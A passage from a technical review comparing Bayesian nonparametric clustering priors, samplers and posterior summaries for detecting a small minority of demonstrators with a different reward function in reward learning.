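| Dirichlet, α = 7.62 | 20.7 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 48.5 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.5, θ = 1 | 20.7 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20.6 | 52.0 |

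On these terms the discount makes every group harder to separate, including a single person, because a positive discount spreads out the prior distribution of the number of clusters. To keep the average at 5.2 while allowing for occasional partitions with many clusters, the prior must also give more probability to partitions with very few. Separating a minority then takes stronger evidence from the data. The prior probability that all hundred people share one cluster is 1% under the Dirichlet process, 9% at σ = 0.25 and 39% at σ = 0.5.

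The heavy tail of a Pitman–Yor prior consists largely of singletons, people alone in their clusters, and the prior also produces fewer clusters of five on average than a Dirichlet process with the same expected number of clusters. With 20.7 expected clusters, the Pitman–Yor prior gives an average of 11.3 singletons and 0.6 clusters of exactly five, compared with 7.1 and 1.1 for the Dirichlet process. With 5.2 expected clusters, a discount of 0.5 raises the expected number of singletons from 1.0 to 2.3 and lowers the expected number of clusters of five from 0.20 to 0.13.

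These differences have little effect on how much data is needed. If the two groups turn right 80% and 20% of the time, the split becomes competitive with six choices per demonstrator under both the Dirichlet process with α = 1 and the Pitman–Yor prior with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5. With θ = −0.348, it takes seven.

### Reinforcement in practice

Statisticians have often regarded reinforcement as an advantage. Lijoi, Mena and Prünster (2007), in *Controlling the reinforcement in Bayesian nonparametric mixture models*, studied it in a close relative of the Pitman–Yor process, the normalized generalized gamma process, which draws a random positive weight for each type and divides it by the total to get the type's share. They report that a discount close to 1 first generates many clusters, most of them small, and that the reinforcement then penalizes the small clusters and favours the few with many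 observations. They consider this very useful in mixture models.

Their description applies to both priors because the partition formulas share the product over cluster sizes, (1 − σ)(2 − σ)…(n_j − 1 − σ). The formulas differ only in the part that depends on the number of people and clusters, so the factor for an additional cluster is no longer θ + kσ, but reinforcement between occupied tables works the same way. This prior also becomes a Dirichlet process as σ approaches zero. *Generalized Negative Binomial Processes and the Representation of Cluster Structures* (2013) calls the result of Lijoi and colleagues intriguing but objects that it doesn't precisely describe the distribution of cluster sizes, which is needed to apply it to a group of a particular size.

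De Blasi and colleagues demonstrate the advantage with a deliberately bad prior. They drew 50 observations from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on 1 and 10, that hardly overlap. They then fitted five models, each calibrated to a prior mean of 25 clusters, so the data had to outweigh the prior for any of the models to recover the true two.

| Prior | Posterior probability of two clusters | Most probable number |
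|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 0.1% | 9 |
| Normalized generalized gamma, σ = 0.25 | 0.4% | 7 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.25 | 1.3% | 6 |
| Normalized generalized gamma, σ = 0.74 | 21% | 3 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.73 | 46% | 2 |

The improvement is large, and De Blasi and colleagues attribute it to the flatter prior on the number of clusters, which the data can override more easily when it is wrong. The estimated densities, however, were similar under all five models. Extra clusters inside a well-defined group do little harm to a density estimate, though they would matter to anyone counting reward types.

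But every surplus cluster in this test was false, and the two real groups were of equal size. With a discount, as with a fixed α, the prior is the same for a false cluster of five as for a real one. Suppose that a learner has found both groups, with 25 members each, and could split five members off one of them. The split lowers the log prior probability by 9.3 nats under the calibrated Dirichlet process and by 13.4 under the Pitman–Yor prior with σ = 0.73. The larger penalty helps suppress surplus clusters in the experiment, but it would also count against a real minority of five. De Blasi and colleagues' results are good evidence for using a discount when the number of clusters is very uncertain and the groups are large, but they are not evidence that a discount protects small groups.

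### Populations with many rare types

The discount σ suits populations in which new types keep appearing. As the number of people n grows, the number of clusters grows like n^σ under a Pitman–Yor prior and like log n under a Dirichlet process. Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, note that this power-law growth makes the Pitman–Yor process well suited to natural language. De Blasi and colleagues recommend a discount that is zero or between 0 and 1 when a sample contains only a small fraction of many types, as in gene sequencing. They consider a negative σ more appropriate when the number of types is limited.

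Their data on *Naegleria*, a single-celled organism, come from a population that suits a Pitman–Yor prior. In one gene library, 346 genes appeared once, 57 twice, 19 three times, 12 four times and 9 five times. Under a Dirichlet process, the expected number of singletons in a large sample is twice the expected number of pairs, whatever the concentration. Under a Pitman–Yor process with discount σ, it is 2/(1 − σ) times the expected number of pairs. The observed ratio is about 6, which suggests a discount of roughly 0.67.

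Most unusual people in a crowd of demonstrators might have a reward function nobody else shares. A Dirichlet process with a fixed α would then give too few expected clusters as the learner recruited more people. The Dirichlet process with α = 7.62 and the Pitman–Yor process with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 both give an expected 20.7 clusters among 100 people. Among 10,000, the expected numbers are 55 and 224, respectively. With 224 clusters already open, the prior penalty for setting a single person apart is 2.7 nats smaller under the Pitman–Yor process. For separating five people from a cluster of 5,000, the penalty is 36.0 nats under the Pitman–Yor process and 37.4 under the Dirichlet process.

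The discount can help a group of five, but only after the learner has found many other types, and even then most of the benefit goes to singletons. A minority with a fixed share of the population gains little from further growth, because the increase in kσ and the penalty of σ log m for the group's size eventually cancel. The running example, with one type held by 95 people and another by five, has no long tail of rare types for the discount to represent.

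The analogy with genes is also limited because a reward learner has to infer people's types from noisy choices. A gene seen once is definitely a distinct type, since sequencing identifies it directly, but a person who seems unlike everyone else may just have made several mistakes.

### Learning the discount from the data

Lijoi and colleagues think the strength of the reinforcement is hard to specify in advance, so they recommend a prior on the discount σ. In the update given by De Blasi and colleagues, the posterior density of σ given a partition is proportional to its prior density times the probability of the partition given σ. Unlike the update for α, this update uses the sizes of the clusters as well as their number.

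The learned discount σ depends on how the learner has arranged the minority, because singletons are evidence for a large discount and a cluster of five is weak evidence for a small one. With θ = 1 and a uniform prior on σ between 0 and 1, the posterior mean of σ is 0.17 if all hundred people share one cluster. It falls to 0.13 if the five people in the minority form their own cluster, and rises to 0.45 if each of them is in a separate cluster.

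Averaging over σ removes most of the extra penalty for a split. Separating the five takes 19.9 nats, compared with 19.7 under the Dirichlet process and 20.6 with σ fixed at 0.5. However, the scattering problem remains. Under the prior, the partition that keeps the five together is only 1.2 times as probable as the one with five singletons, compared with 24 times under the Dirichlet process.

A sampler that alternates between updating the partition and the discount σ could get stuck in a wrong partition. When the five demonstrators are in separate clusters, it will tend to draw σ near 0.45, where the prior favours the singletons over the group by about 5 to 1. When they are grouped together, it will tend to draw σ near 0.13, where the prior favours the group by about 4 to 1. Starting the sampler from both arrangements would show whether it can move between them.

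Two clusters also give little information about the discount σ. With the five in their own group, the posterior standard deviation of σ is 0.12, almost as large as its mean, so the prior on σ still matters a good deal. The *Naegleria* library, with hundreds of observed types, is far more informative about σ.

Learning the discount σ does not remove the preference for unequal clusters either. Lee and Sang prove that the preference holds under any prior on σ, because it holds for each value of σ separately. Miller and Harrison's inconsistency proof covers only a fixed discount, so it leaves open whether learning σ would stop surplus clusters from persisting as the crowd grows.

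## Can a prior without the preference for large clusters do better?

When the number of clusters is fixed, the pull of large clusters makes both the Dirichlet process and the Pitman–Yor process favour unequal sizes. This can favour small groups, even though statisticians often describe the Dirichlet process as a prior under which the rich get richer. At α = 1, separating the five lowers the log prior probability by 19.7 nats relative to the merged partition, and an even split lowers it by 70.0, so separating the five is about 7 × 10²¹ times as probable as the even split. The main alternative to separating the five is merging them with the rest, so a prior that favours more equal sizes need not help them.

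### Why the usual priors favour unequal clusters

Lee and Sang define this preference exactly. A partition becomes more balanced when one person moves to a cluster at least two people smaller than their own and the number of clusters stays the same. A prior is balance-averse if such moves never raise the probability of a partition, balance-seeking if they never lower it, and balance-neutral if they leave it unchanged. The definition doesn't rank every pair of partitions. For example, one such move can turn clusters of 6, 3 and 1 into either 6, 2 and 2 or 5, 4 and 1, and common measures of evenness disagree about which of these two is more balanced.

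Their main theorem covers priors with a product form,

P(partition) = V(n, k) × W(n₁) × … × W(n_k),

where V depends only on the numbers of people and clusters, and W depends on the size of one cluster. Such a prior is balance-averse exactly when W is log-convex, meaning that W(s)² ≤ W(s − 1)W(s + 1) for every size s from 2 upwards. Equivalently, the ratio W(s + 1)/W(s) never falls as s grows. This ratio is the relative weight with which a newcomer joins a cluster of s people, so attracting newcomers to large clusters and favouring unequal sizes are the same property. Whether a small group gets a cluster at all also depends on V.

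Most of these priors are also consistent across sample sizes, meaning that applying the prior to 100 people and ignoring one gives the same probabilities as applying it to 99. A product-form prior is consistent only if the ratio is s − σ for some σ below 1, with σ = 0 for the Dirichlet process. This ratio rises with s, so every consistent prior of this form is balance-averse, except in the neutral limit as σ goes to minus infinity, where all clusters become equally likely to gain a new member.

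Lee and Sang conjecture that every exchangeable prior that is consistent across sample sizes is balance-averse. A short argument suggests that they are right. Kingman proved that any such prior is equivalent to drawing the types' population shares at random and then assigning people to types independently (some people may have a type nobody shares). If two types have shares x and y, a particular division of 100 people into groups of 95 and 5 has probability x⁹⁵y⁵ + x⁵y⁹⁵, and a particular division into two groups of 50 has probability 2x⁵⁰y⁵⁰. The first probability is never smaller than the second, and if both types exist, the two probabilities are equal only when x = y. Muirhead's inequality extends the comparison to more types. Being unsure which types are common is therefore enough to make a prior favour unequal clusters.

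### What neutrality costs the five

Lee and Sang also identify the only exchangeable, consistent priors that are balance-neutral. They have the form

P(partition) = Σ q(K) K(K − 1)…(K − k + 1) / Kⁿ,

where the sum runs over all K from k upwards. The formula describes drawing a number of types K from a distribution q, giving every type the same share 1/K, and assigning people independently.

If q allows a single type, the merged partition has a probability of about q(1), and each division into two clusters has a probability of about q(2)/2⁹⁹. When q(1) and q(2) are equal, the prior therefore favors the merged partition over separating the five by 99 log 2, or 68.6 nats, instead of 19.7. With choice probabilities of 80% and 20%, it takes 19 choices from each demonstrator, instead of six, to outweigh this and the penalty for a second reward.

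If q assumes exactly two types with equal shares, every partition into one or two clusters has the same probability, so the prior doesn't penalize the split. But only one of these 2⁹⁹ partitions merges everyone, so the learner would report two clusters even if all hundred records were identical. It would also sort people poorly. Because the shares are equal, anyone who turned right at least three times out of five would go to the minority cluster, which would contain about ten people on average, more than half of them from the majority.

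Lee and Sang suggest the neutral prior as a noninformative choice, since it gives equal probability to all partitions with the same number of clusters. But far more of those partitions are nearly even than uneven. Given two clusters, the chance that the smaller has five people or fewer is about 1 in 10²² under the neutral prior, compared with 45% under the Dirichlet process. Lee and Sang argue that only the probabilities of individual partitions matter for the posterior. This is reasonable when reporting the MAP partition, but not when asking whether any small group exists.

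### A limit on what any prior can achieve

There is little room for improvement. An exchangeable prior takes no account of who people are, so under any such prior the 18.1 nats for specifying which five form the group remain. The cost of separating them is therefore

18.1 + log [ P(everyone together) / P(some five set apart) ] nats.

A prior that made some group of five as probable as no group would remove only the Dirichlet process's other 1.6 nats, less than half of what one more choice from each demonstrator provides. Going below 18.1 nats requires a prior that makes some group of five more probable than no group. Knowing the types' shares in advance did this and lowered the figure to 14.7 nats.

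The same formula explains why the neutral prior does so badly. That prior gives so little total probability to all the possible splits into 95 and 5 that the second term is about 50 nats.

### Mixtures of finite mixtures

A mixture of finite mixtures assumes that the population has a finite but unknown number of types, K. It draws K from a prior p(K), then draws the types' shares from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ. In *Is infinity that far?*, Argiento and De Iorio (2019) stress that K can exceed the number of clusters in the sample, since some types may have no members among the people observed. They also note that a small γ favours uneven shares and a large γ even ones.

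Greve and colleagues give the partition probability as

P(partition) = V(n, k) ∏ Γ(n_j + γ)/Γ(γ),

V(n, k) = Σ p(K) [K!/(K − k)!] Γ(γK)/Γ(γK + n).

A newcomer joins an existing cluster with weight n_j + γ, so larger clusters are still more likely to gain the newcomer, but by less than under the Dirichlet process. For p(K), Greve and colleagues list a geometric prior in which K + 1 types are 0.9 times as probable as K. With this prior and γ = 1, separating the five lowers the log prior probability by 22.1 nats, and dividing the hundred evenly lowers it by 70.8.

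Both figures are 4.0 nats more than the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the group, because γ = 1 makes every size of minority equally probable once there are two clusters. The Dirichlet process puts more of that probability on small groups. Raising γ to 10 increases the penalty for the five to 31.3 nats, and as γ grows without limit, the prior approaches the neutral one. The prior on K matters much less. At γ = 1, the penalty is 22.0 nats if K is uniform between 1 and 30, and 23.0 under a beta-negative-binomial prior that Greve and colleagues also consider. They also describe a "dynamic" version, with γ = α/K, which approaches the Dirichlet process as K grows. At α = 1, its penalty is about 21 nats under the geometric prior.

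The finite mixture has a slightly higher penalty but produces fewer false clusters. When all hundred records are identical and the base distribution has a range of 10, the odds of two clusters against one are about 0.06 for the finite mixture with γ = 1 and 0.65 for the Dirichlet process with α = 1. But lowering α to 0.1 has almost the same effect, with odds of 0.07 and a penalty of 22.0 nats for the five.

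The two priors differ mainly in the sizes of their false clusters. Clusters of five people or fewer account for about 70% of the surplus probability under the Dirichlet process and about a quarter under the finite mixture. The penalty for separating one person is 8.6 nats under the finite mixture and 6.9 under the Dirichlet process with α = 0.1. A finite mixture is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to find groups of five but not single outliers. It is less suitable if new types keep appearing as the learner recruits more people.

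### Changing the seating rule

Another approach is to change the rule by which newcomers choose a cluster. Under the uniform process, which Wallach and colleagues studied, a newcomer joins each of the k existing clusters with probability 1/(k + θ), regardless of the cluster's size, and opens a new one with probability θ/(k + θ). They fitted the model to 1,000 abstracts of carbon nanotechnology patents and tested its predictions on 200 others. The uniform process gave the unseen abstracts a higher probability than the Dirichlet process did at every concentration they tried.

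This rule gives up exchangeability, so the probability of a partition depends on the order in which people arrive. At θ = 1, each person who arrives after the second cluster has opened adds log(3/2), or 0.41 nats, to the prior penalty for the split. The penalty for separating the five is 1.6 nats if they all arrive last and 39.7 nats if one of them arrives second. It averages about 34 nats over random orders, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Wallach and colleagues found that reordering their patent abstracts changed the log probability much less than switching between sampled partitions did. That is reassuring for patents, but for a group of five demonstrators, an arbitrary ordering could matter more than one more choice from everyone.

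The uniform process also makes a dominant majority very unlikely. It produces about √(2θn) clusters in large samples, which suggests about 14 for 100 people when θ = 1. Even if all hundred records were identical, the odds would favor two clusters over one by hundreds of billions to one.

The powered Chinese restaurant process raises each cluster's size n_j to a power r, so a new observation joins cluster j with weight n_j^r and opens a new cluster with weight α. Lu, Li and Dunson (2018), in *Reducing over-clustering via the powered Chinese restaurant process*, set r above 1 to remove small clusters. Poux-Medard, Velcin and Loudcher (2021), in *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions*, allow r above or below 1 but are mostly interested in values below 1, because they worry that a Dirichlet process could miss a small outbreak of news on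 Twitter.

Both groups say that the process is not exchangeable, and as a seating rule it isn't. But the sampler that Lu and colleagues describe treats each person in turn as the last to arrive. Those updates are exactly the ones for the prior

P(partition) ∝ α^k ∏ [(n_j − 1)!]^r,

which doesn't depend on order. Only consistency across sample sizes is lost. Under this prior the cost of separating the five is 19.7r − log α, so at α = 1 it is 21.7 nats when r = 1.1 and 15.8 when r = 0.8.

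The lower figure comes with a large increase in false clusters. At r = 0.8, the odds of two clusters against one are about 35,000 to 1 when all hundred records are identical, and most of these false splits divide the crowd nearly in half. Returning the odds to 0.65 would require an α of about 0.00002, which raises the penalty for separating the five to 26.7 nats. The Dirichlet process therefore finds the five more easily at the same risk of a false cluster.

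The Dirichlet process also does better than a power above 1. Setting r to 1.1 reduces the odds of a false cluster to 0.22. A Dirichlet process with α = 1/3 achieves the same reduction with a smaller penalty for separating the five, 20.8 nats instead of 21.7.

The published experiments test other situations. Lu and colleagues clustered 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1 to 4 and found an average of 4.08 clusters with r = 1.05, compared with 4.58 for the Dirichlet process. The four digits were about equally common, so suppressing small clusters was unlikely to remove a real one. They also chose r by cross-validation with a loss that deliberately favours fewer clusters. In a simulation with 2,000 observations from three overlapping groups, the powered process came closest to the right number of clusters, but its grouping was less accurate than the Dirichlet process's by one of their two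 measures.

Poux-Medard and colleagues mapped 4,300 Roman tomb inscriptions containing the string "Antoni". The ordinary process missed most of the regional clusters they expected. With r = 0.9, the expected clusters appeared, along with some unexpected ones, and with r = 0.8, Italy split into three clusters. They had no true grouping to check the results against. They also kept α at 1 throughout, so the test doesn't show whether a larger α would have recovered the same regions.

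### Priors that keep every cluster small

Some applications need clusters that stay small however much data arrives. In entity resolution, the task of finding records that describe the same person, no one should have 50,000 records in a database of a million. *Microclustering* (Miller, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) defines the microclustering property, which requires the largest cluster's share of the data to go to zero as the data grow. Kingman's theorem implies that a prior that is both exchangeable and consistent across sample sizes can have this property only if it puts each record in its own cluster. *Microclustering* gives up consistency, as does *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution* (Zanella, Betancourt and colleagues, 2016).

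Zanella and colleagues proposed two models that draw the number of clusters, and then the size of each, from chosen distributions. These models recovered the true groupings better than Dirichlet process and Pitman–Yor mixtures in almost all tests based on an Italian household survey and an American survey of older people. On two noisier data sets, based on records of deaths in Syria, neither kind of model was consistently better.

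With the parameters that Zanella and colleagues use to illustrate one of these models, separating the five lowers the log prior probability by 18.1 nats, slightly less than under the Dirichlet process. But the same parameters imply an average of 34 clusters among 100 people and make it extremely improbable that all 100 belong to one cluster. The property itself also rules out a majority cluster that keeps 95% of the population as the population grows.

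Lee and Sang's balance-seeking priors are even less suitable. In one of them, the weight for joining a cluster falls with each member and reaches zero at a fixed maximum size. Lee and Sang set the maximum to five for a survey with 4,116 records of 1,000 people. Compared with a balance-averse prior, this reduced the share of true matches missed from 4.9% to 4.3% but raised the share of false matches from 3.0% to 4.6%. Both changes occurred because the prior merged more records and left fewer singletons, so a prior that discourages large clusters can produce fewer small ones.

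### Which prior suits one majority and a few small types?

The table shows the penalty, in nats, for separating a particular group from a single cluster of 100, and the odds of two clusters against one when all the records are identical. The finite mixtures and the neutral prior use the geometric prior on K. The powered rows use the order-free prior above.

| Prior | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Odds of a false second cluster |
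|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 19.7 | 70.0 | 0.65 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 0.1 | 22.0 | 72.3 | 0.07 |
| Finite mixture, γ = 0.1 | 21.5 | 71.7 | 0.1 |
| Finite mixture, γ = 1 | 22.1 | 70.8 | 0.06 |
| Finite mixture, γ = 10 | 31.3 | 69.6 | 0.05 |
| Balance-neutral | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0.05 |
| Uniform process, θ = 1 (average order) | 34 | 39 | over 10¹¹ |
| Powered, r = 1.1, α = 1 | 21.7 | 77.0 | 0.22 |
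| Powered, r = 0.8, α = 1 | 15.8 | 56.0 | 35,000 |
| Microclustering, illustrative parameters | 18.1 | 66.8 | 3.5 |

A prior that favors unequal cluster sizes suits a population with one majority and a few small types. The best candidates are the Dirichlet process and the finite mixture with γ no larger than 1. The choice between them depends on whether the number of types is likely to keep growing, and it changes the penalty for the five by only 2 or 3 nats. Two priors in the table have lower penalties than the Dirichlet process because they make a single cluster improbable, whether or not a minority exists.

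A larger saving requires information about who the five might be, which an exchangeable prior can't use. Lee and Sang mention priors that use people's recorded characteristics. Suppose the learner knew that any minority would come from a particular twenty of the hundred demonstrators, perhaps because those twenty had trained elsewhere. Then there would be only 15,504 ways to choose the five, and specifying them would take 9.6 nats instead of 18.1.

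## How can one tell whether a small group was missed or invented?

No prior replaces evidence, so a learner that finds one cluster among a hundred demonstrators may have missed a group of five, and a learner that finds two may have invented a group. A learner can miss a group because the demonstrations contain too little evidence, because the algorithm never reaches the partition that separates the group, or because the final summary leaves the group out. More demonstrations fix the first problem but not the other two.

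### When the sampler never reaches the split

Most samplers reassign one demonstrator at a time, so they have to pass through the partitions between the merged partition and the full split. Suppose the minority turns right 80% of the time and the majority 20%, with six choices per person and α = 1. The table gives the log posterior probability of each of these partitions relative to the merged one, including the penalty for a second reward.

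| Minority members set apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nats relative to merging | 0 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.9 |

The first person's six choices offset much of the prior odds against the first move, and a sampler can easily cross a dip of 1.5 nats.

The dip is deeper when the reward has many weights, because setting the first person apart incurs most of the penalty for a second reward. In the Gaussian example with ten weights, that first move accounts for 13.8 of the 21.6 nats. At the distance where the full split and the merged partition are equally probable, the partition with two people set apart is about 1,700 times less probable than either.

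These figures assume that the sampler averages over all possible rewards for a new cluster. That average usually has no simple formula for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so samplers like Choi and Kim's draw one reward from the base distribution instead. With ten weights, at most about one draw in 250 fits a typical minority member as well as the majority's reward does. The sampler proposes a new cluster for a minority member about once every 20 passes, so it proposes one with a suitable reward about once every 5,000 passes. Katupilla and Lakshminath's ObjectWorld runs, which used a different reward model, had not converged after 300 passes.

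Split–merge moves avoid the intermediate partitions by reassigning many people at once. The sampler picks two demonstrators at random. If they are in different clusters, it proposes merging those clusters. If they share a cluster, it proposes splitting it, with one of the two in each part. *Speeding up the ordered allocation sampler* (2025) follows Jain and Neal in using "restricted" scans to distribute the other members: the sampler reassigns them one at a time, but only between the two new clusters. It then accepts or rejects the whole change, with acceptance probability

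min { 1, [q(new) / q(old)] × [T(old | new) / T(new | old)] },

where q is the posterior probability of a partition and T is the probability of proposing one partition from the other. The intermediate partitions don't appear in this formula. In the running example, 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain one minority and one majority member, so about one attempt in ten starts from a suitable pair.

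Some evidence suggests that these moves change what a sampler finds. *A Split-Merge MCMC Algorithm for the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (2012) reports a test on synthetic data in which the best solution had four topics with one-at-a-time sampling and five when split–merge moves were added. The sampler seldom reversed a split or merge once it had accepted one, and the paper recommends using the moves early in a run. A run without reversals may find a good partition, but it can't reliably estimate whether that partition has 40% or 90% of the posterior probability.

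A split–merge sampler still has to propose a good split. *Particle Gibbs Split-Merge Sampling for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2015) notes that good merges are simple to design but good splits are not. *Common Failure Modes of Subcluster-based Sampling in Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) describes a sampler that keeps two subclusters inside each cluster as a candidate split, and almost always rejects the split if they divide the data badly. This could easily happen here, since an even division of the hundred demonstrators lowers the log prior by 70 nats and leaves the minority mixed with half the majority. *Escaping the curse of dimensionality in Bayesian model based clustering* (2020) alternates at random between split–merge moves, which make large changes, and moves that adjust one membership at a time.

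Some applications don't need the extra moves. *Bayesian Inference for Linear Dynamic Models with Dirichlet Process Mixtures* acknowledges that one-at-a-time sampling can get stuck but reports that it worked efficiently in its applications. The samplers in *Sampling from Dirichlet process mixture models with unknown concentration parameter* (2013), however, had trouble escaping local modes, and their results depended on where they started.

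A researcher can check whether the sampler missed a group by starting some runs with everyone in one cluster and others with everyone in separate clusters. The researcher can also score a suspected group's partition directly, by multiplying its prior probability by the average likelihood of each cluster. If that partition scores higher than any the sampler visited, the sampler has missed it. If it scores far below the merged partition, the demonstrations don't support separating those people.

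### When the summary hides the group

Even a sampler that works perfectly produces thousands of partitions, and researchers usually report only one. Suppose that the posterior gives 60% to the partition with everyone together, 30% to the one with all five minority members apart, and 10% to one that separates only four of them and leaves the fifth, Z, with the majority. The matrix shows the co-clustering probabilities for two majority members, A and B, and three minority members, V, W and Z. (The other two minority members have the same values as V and W.)

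| | A | B | V | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| V | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| W | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The MAP partition is a single cluster, as in the earlier example with a 60% and a 40% partition, although the five are visible in the matrix. Binder's loss, a common alternative, counts the pairs that a summary wrongly separates or joins. With equal penalties for the two errors, minimizing it also gives one cluster, because every entry in the matrix is above one half. Minimizing the variation of information, which measures the information two partitions do not share, gives the same result.

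Unequal penalties change the result. If wrongly joining a pair is penalized more than about 1.5 times as heavily as wrongly separating one, Binder's loss separates four of the five, and at about 2.2 it separates Z too. A researcher looking for minorities has reason to weight the errors this way, but doing so also makes false groups more likely. It is safer to report the matrix as well, or at least each person's average co-clustering probability with the largest cluster.

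Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) found in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* that the choice of summary can matter a great deal. They simulated four groups with shares of 44%, 30%, 25% and 1%, and generated 50 data sets of 500 observations and 50 of 10,000. In the smaller sets the rarest group has about five members, as in the running example, but its centre lies about five standard deviations from the nearest other centre, which makes this an easy test. The posteriors for these sets were mostly concentrated on the correct number of clusters, but that doesn't establish whether the rarest group was one of the four.

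With 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process often gave more than four clusters. The variation of information summary and Medvedovic's method, which applies hierarchical clustering to the co-clustering matrix, still returned exactly four in all 50 data sets. Other summaries did much worse, and one based on the adjusted Rand index returned 161 clusters in one data set.

Medvedovic's method did well partly because it is conservative. At the usual setting, it keeps two clusters apart only if the co-clustering probability between them is about 1% or less. It would therefore merge the five people in the matrix above into another cluster, even if the posterior probability that they were a separate group were 95%.

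### Why a small cluster is weak evidence

A small cluster in the posterior may not correspond to a real minority. With α fixed at 1, the prior alone produces an average of 2.3 clusters of five people or fewer among 100, and Miller and Harrison proved that surplus clusters persist as the sample grows. The surplus grew at ordinary sample sizes in Lu and colleagues' simulation of three overlapping groups, where the Dirichlet process found an average of 5.3 clusters with 300 observations and 5.8 with 2,000.

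Greve and colleagues suggest comparing the posterior partitions with the prior ones to check whether the model has learned from the data. For small groups, this means comparing the average number of small clusters under the prior and the posterior. If the prior average were already 2.3, a posterior average of 2.3 would be no evidence for a minority.

Checking whether the same people keep appearing together is more informative. Chaumeny and colleagues think good summaries remove surplus clusters because these are small and scattered across the samples. If all hundred records are identical, with α = 1 and a base range of 10, any two people share a cluster in about 96% of samples (ignoring partitions with three or more clusters). Surplus clusters thus slightly lower the entries for all pairs in the co-clustering matrix, which records how often each pair shares a cluster. A real group of five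 that is separated in 40% of samples instead lowers the 475 entries between its members and the other 95 people to 0.6, and leaves the 10 entries within the group at 1.

A stable block can also arise by chance. For example, the learner may group together the five or six majority members who happen to turn right at least three times in five choices. It may group the same people in sample after sample because every sample uses the same records.

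A researcher can check by collecting new demonstrations from the same people. A majority member has a 6% chance of turning right at least three times in another five choices, while a minority member has a 94% chance. On average, 0.3 majority members would do so in both sets of five choices, compared with 4.4 of the five minority members. A researcher who can't collect more demonstrations could hold some back for this check, though that leaves less evidence for finding the group.

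### Groups created by a wrong model of behaviour

Holding back demonstrations doesn't help if the model misdescribes how people of one type behave, because the held-back data will show the same misfit. Rajkowski's example of a population spread evenly between −1 and 1 shows how small the misfit can be. If the learner assumes a within-cluster standard deviation of σ, the best partition cuts the range into K equal pieces, where K is one of the two whole numbers nearest to 1/(σ√3). The data inside each piece then have about the assumed variance.

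The true standard deviation is 0.58, and by Rajkowski's criterion two clusters score higher than one when σ is below 0.42. He notes that the variance of the whole sample gives an upper limit for this parameter, but that the parameter has no natural lower limit.

The cuts are also arbitrary. For a population spread evenly over a disc, every rotation of the best partition scores equally well, so chance features of the sample determine where the cuts fall, and refitting the model to a new sample would move them. A cut that moves substantially suggests an invented group, though one that stays in place doesn't prove that the groups have different rewards.

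In reward learning, differences in carefulness can have the same effect. Suppose that all hundred people value the left-hand route by 1 more than the right-hand one, but half have β = 1.73 and turn right 15% of the time, while the other half have β = 1.10 and turn right 25% of the time. A learner that assumes one β for everyone can explain the difference only by giving the halves different rewards. At about 94 choices per person, the evidence for two rewards outweighs the combined penalties for an even split (70 nats) and for a second reward. Longer records help the learner find a real minority, but they also make it more likely to mistake differences in carefulness for differences in preference. One remedy is to let β vary between people.

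Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove a general result of this kind for mixtures of finite mixtures. Suppose the true distribution of the data is not a finite mixture of the shapes the model allows, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as one likes. Then, under mild conditions on those shapes, the posterior probability of any given number of components goes to 0 as the data grow, because the model keeps adding components to improve the approximation. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for Dirichlet process mixtures.

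The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed number of choices between two routes, because a finite number of types can exactly reproduce any mixture of Boltzmann-rational people. It is more relevant to demonstrations with continuous measurements, such as speed or steering angle.

One of their experiments resembles the problem of detecting a small minority. They drew 99% of the data from two normally distributed groups and 1% from a third group with a more sharply peaked distribution, centred well away from the others. The correct number of clusters was three, but the inferred number kept rising as the sample grew. A model can therefore split a real minority into several groups if it doesn't describe the members' behaviour exactly.

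Assuming the wrong cluster shape can add many clusters in practice. Chaumeny and colleagues clustered 3,005 mouse brain cells of seven known types, using measurements of ten genes. When the model allowed the genes to be correlated within a cluster, the most probable number of clusters was eight under both the Dirichlet process and a mixture of finite mixtures. When it didn't, the number was 18 under the Dirichlet process and 16 under the mixture of finite mixtures. So the wrong cluster shape added eight to ten clusters, while the choice of prior changed the number by at most two. Agreement with the known types was modest in every case (adjusted Rand index between 0.33 and 0.38).

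Better summaries didn't correct this. In simulations where the model wrongly assumed no correlation, the variation of information usually returned seven clusters instead of four. Chaumeny and colleagues suggest that such models mostly subdivide real groups, so the results remain fairly easy to interpret. Subdivision is less of a problem for a biologist, who can recognise two halves of one cell type, than for a reward learner, where a piece of the majority looks just like a newly discovered minority.

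Merging the pieces afterwards is a possible remedy. Finak, Bashashati and colleagues (2009), in *Merging Mixture Components for Cell Population Identification in Flow Cytometry*, report that it gives better estimates of the number of cell populations. But some merging rules would absorb a small group, such as the rule that joins components sharing a single peak in the fitted distribution. For two normal groups with equal variances, a 5% minority has its own peak only when it is at least 3.6 standard deviations from the majority. Splitting the two groups already becomes competitive at 3.0, so this rule would undo some correct splits.

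### Rare cells

Experiments on blood cells provide a check because researchers add the rare group themselves and so know it is there. Flow cytometry measures fluorescent markers on individual cells, and the T cells that recognise a particular target often make up 0.1% of the total or less. Cron, Gouttefangeas and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Modeling for Rare Event Detection and Cell Subset Alignment*, added engineered T cells to blood samples in known proportions. They compared Dirichlet process mixtures fitted to each sample separately with a hierarchical version fitted to all the samples together. In the hierarchical version, each cluster has the same location and shape in every sample, and only its share varies.

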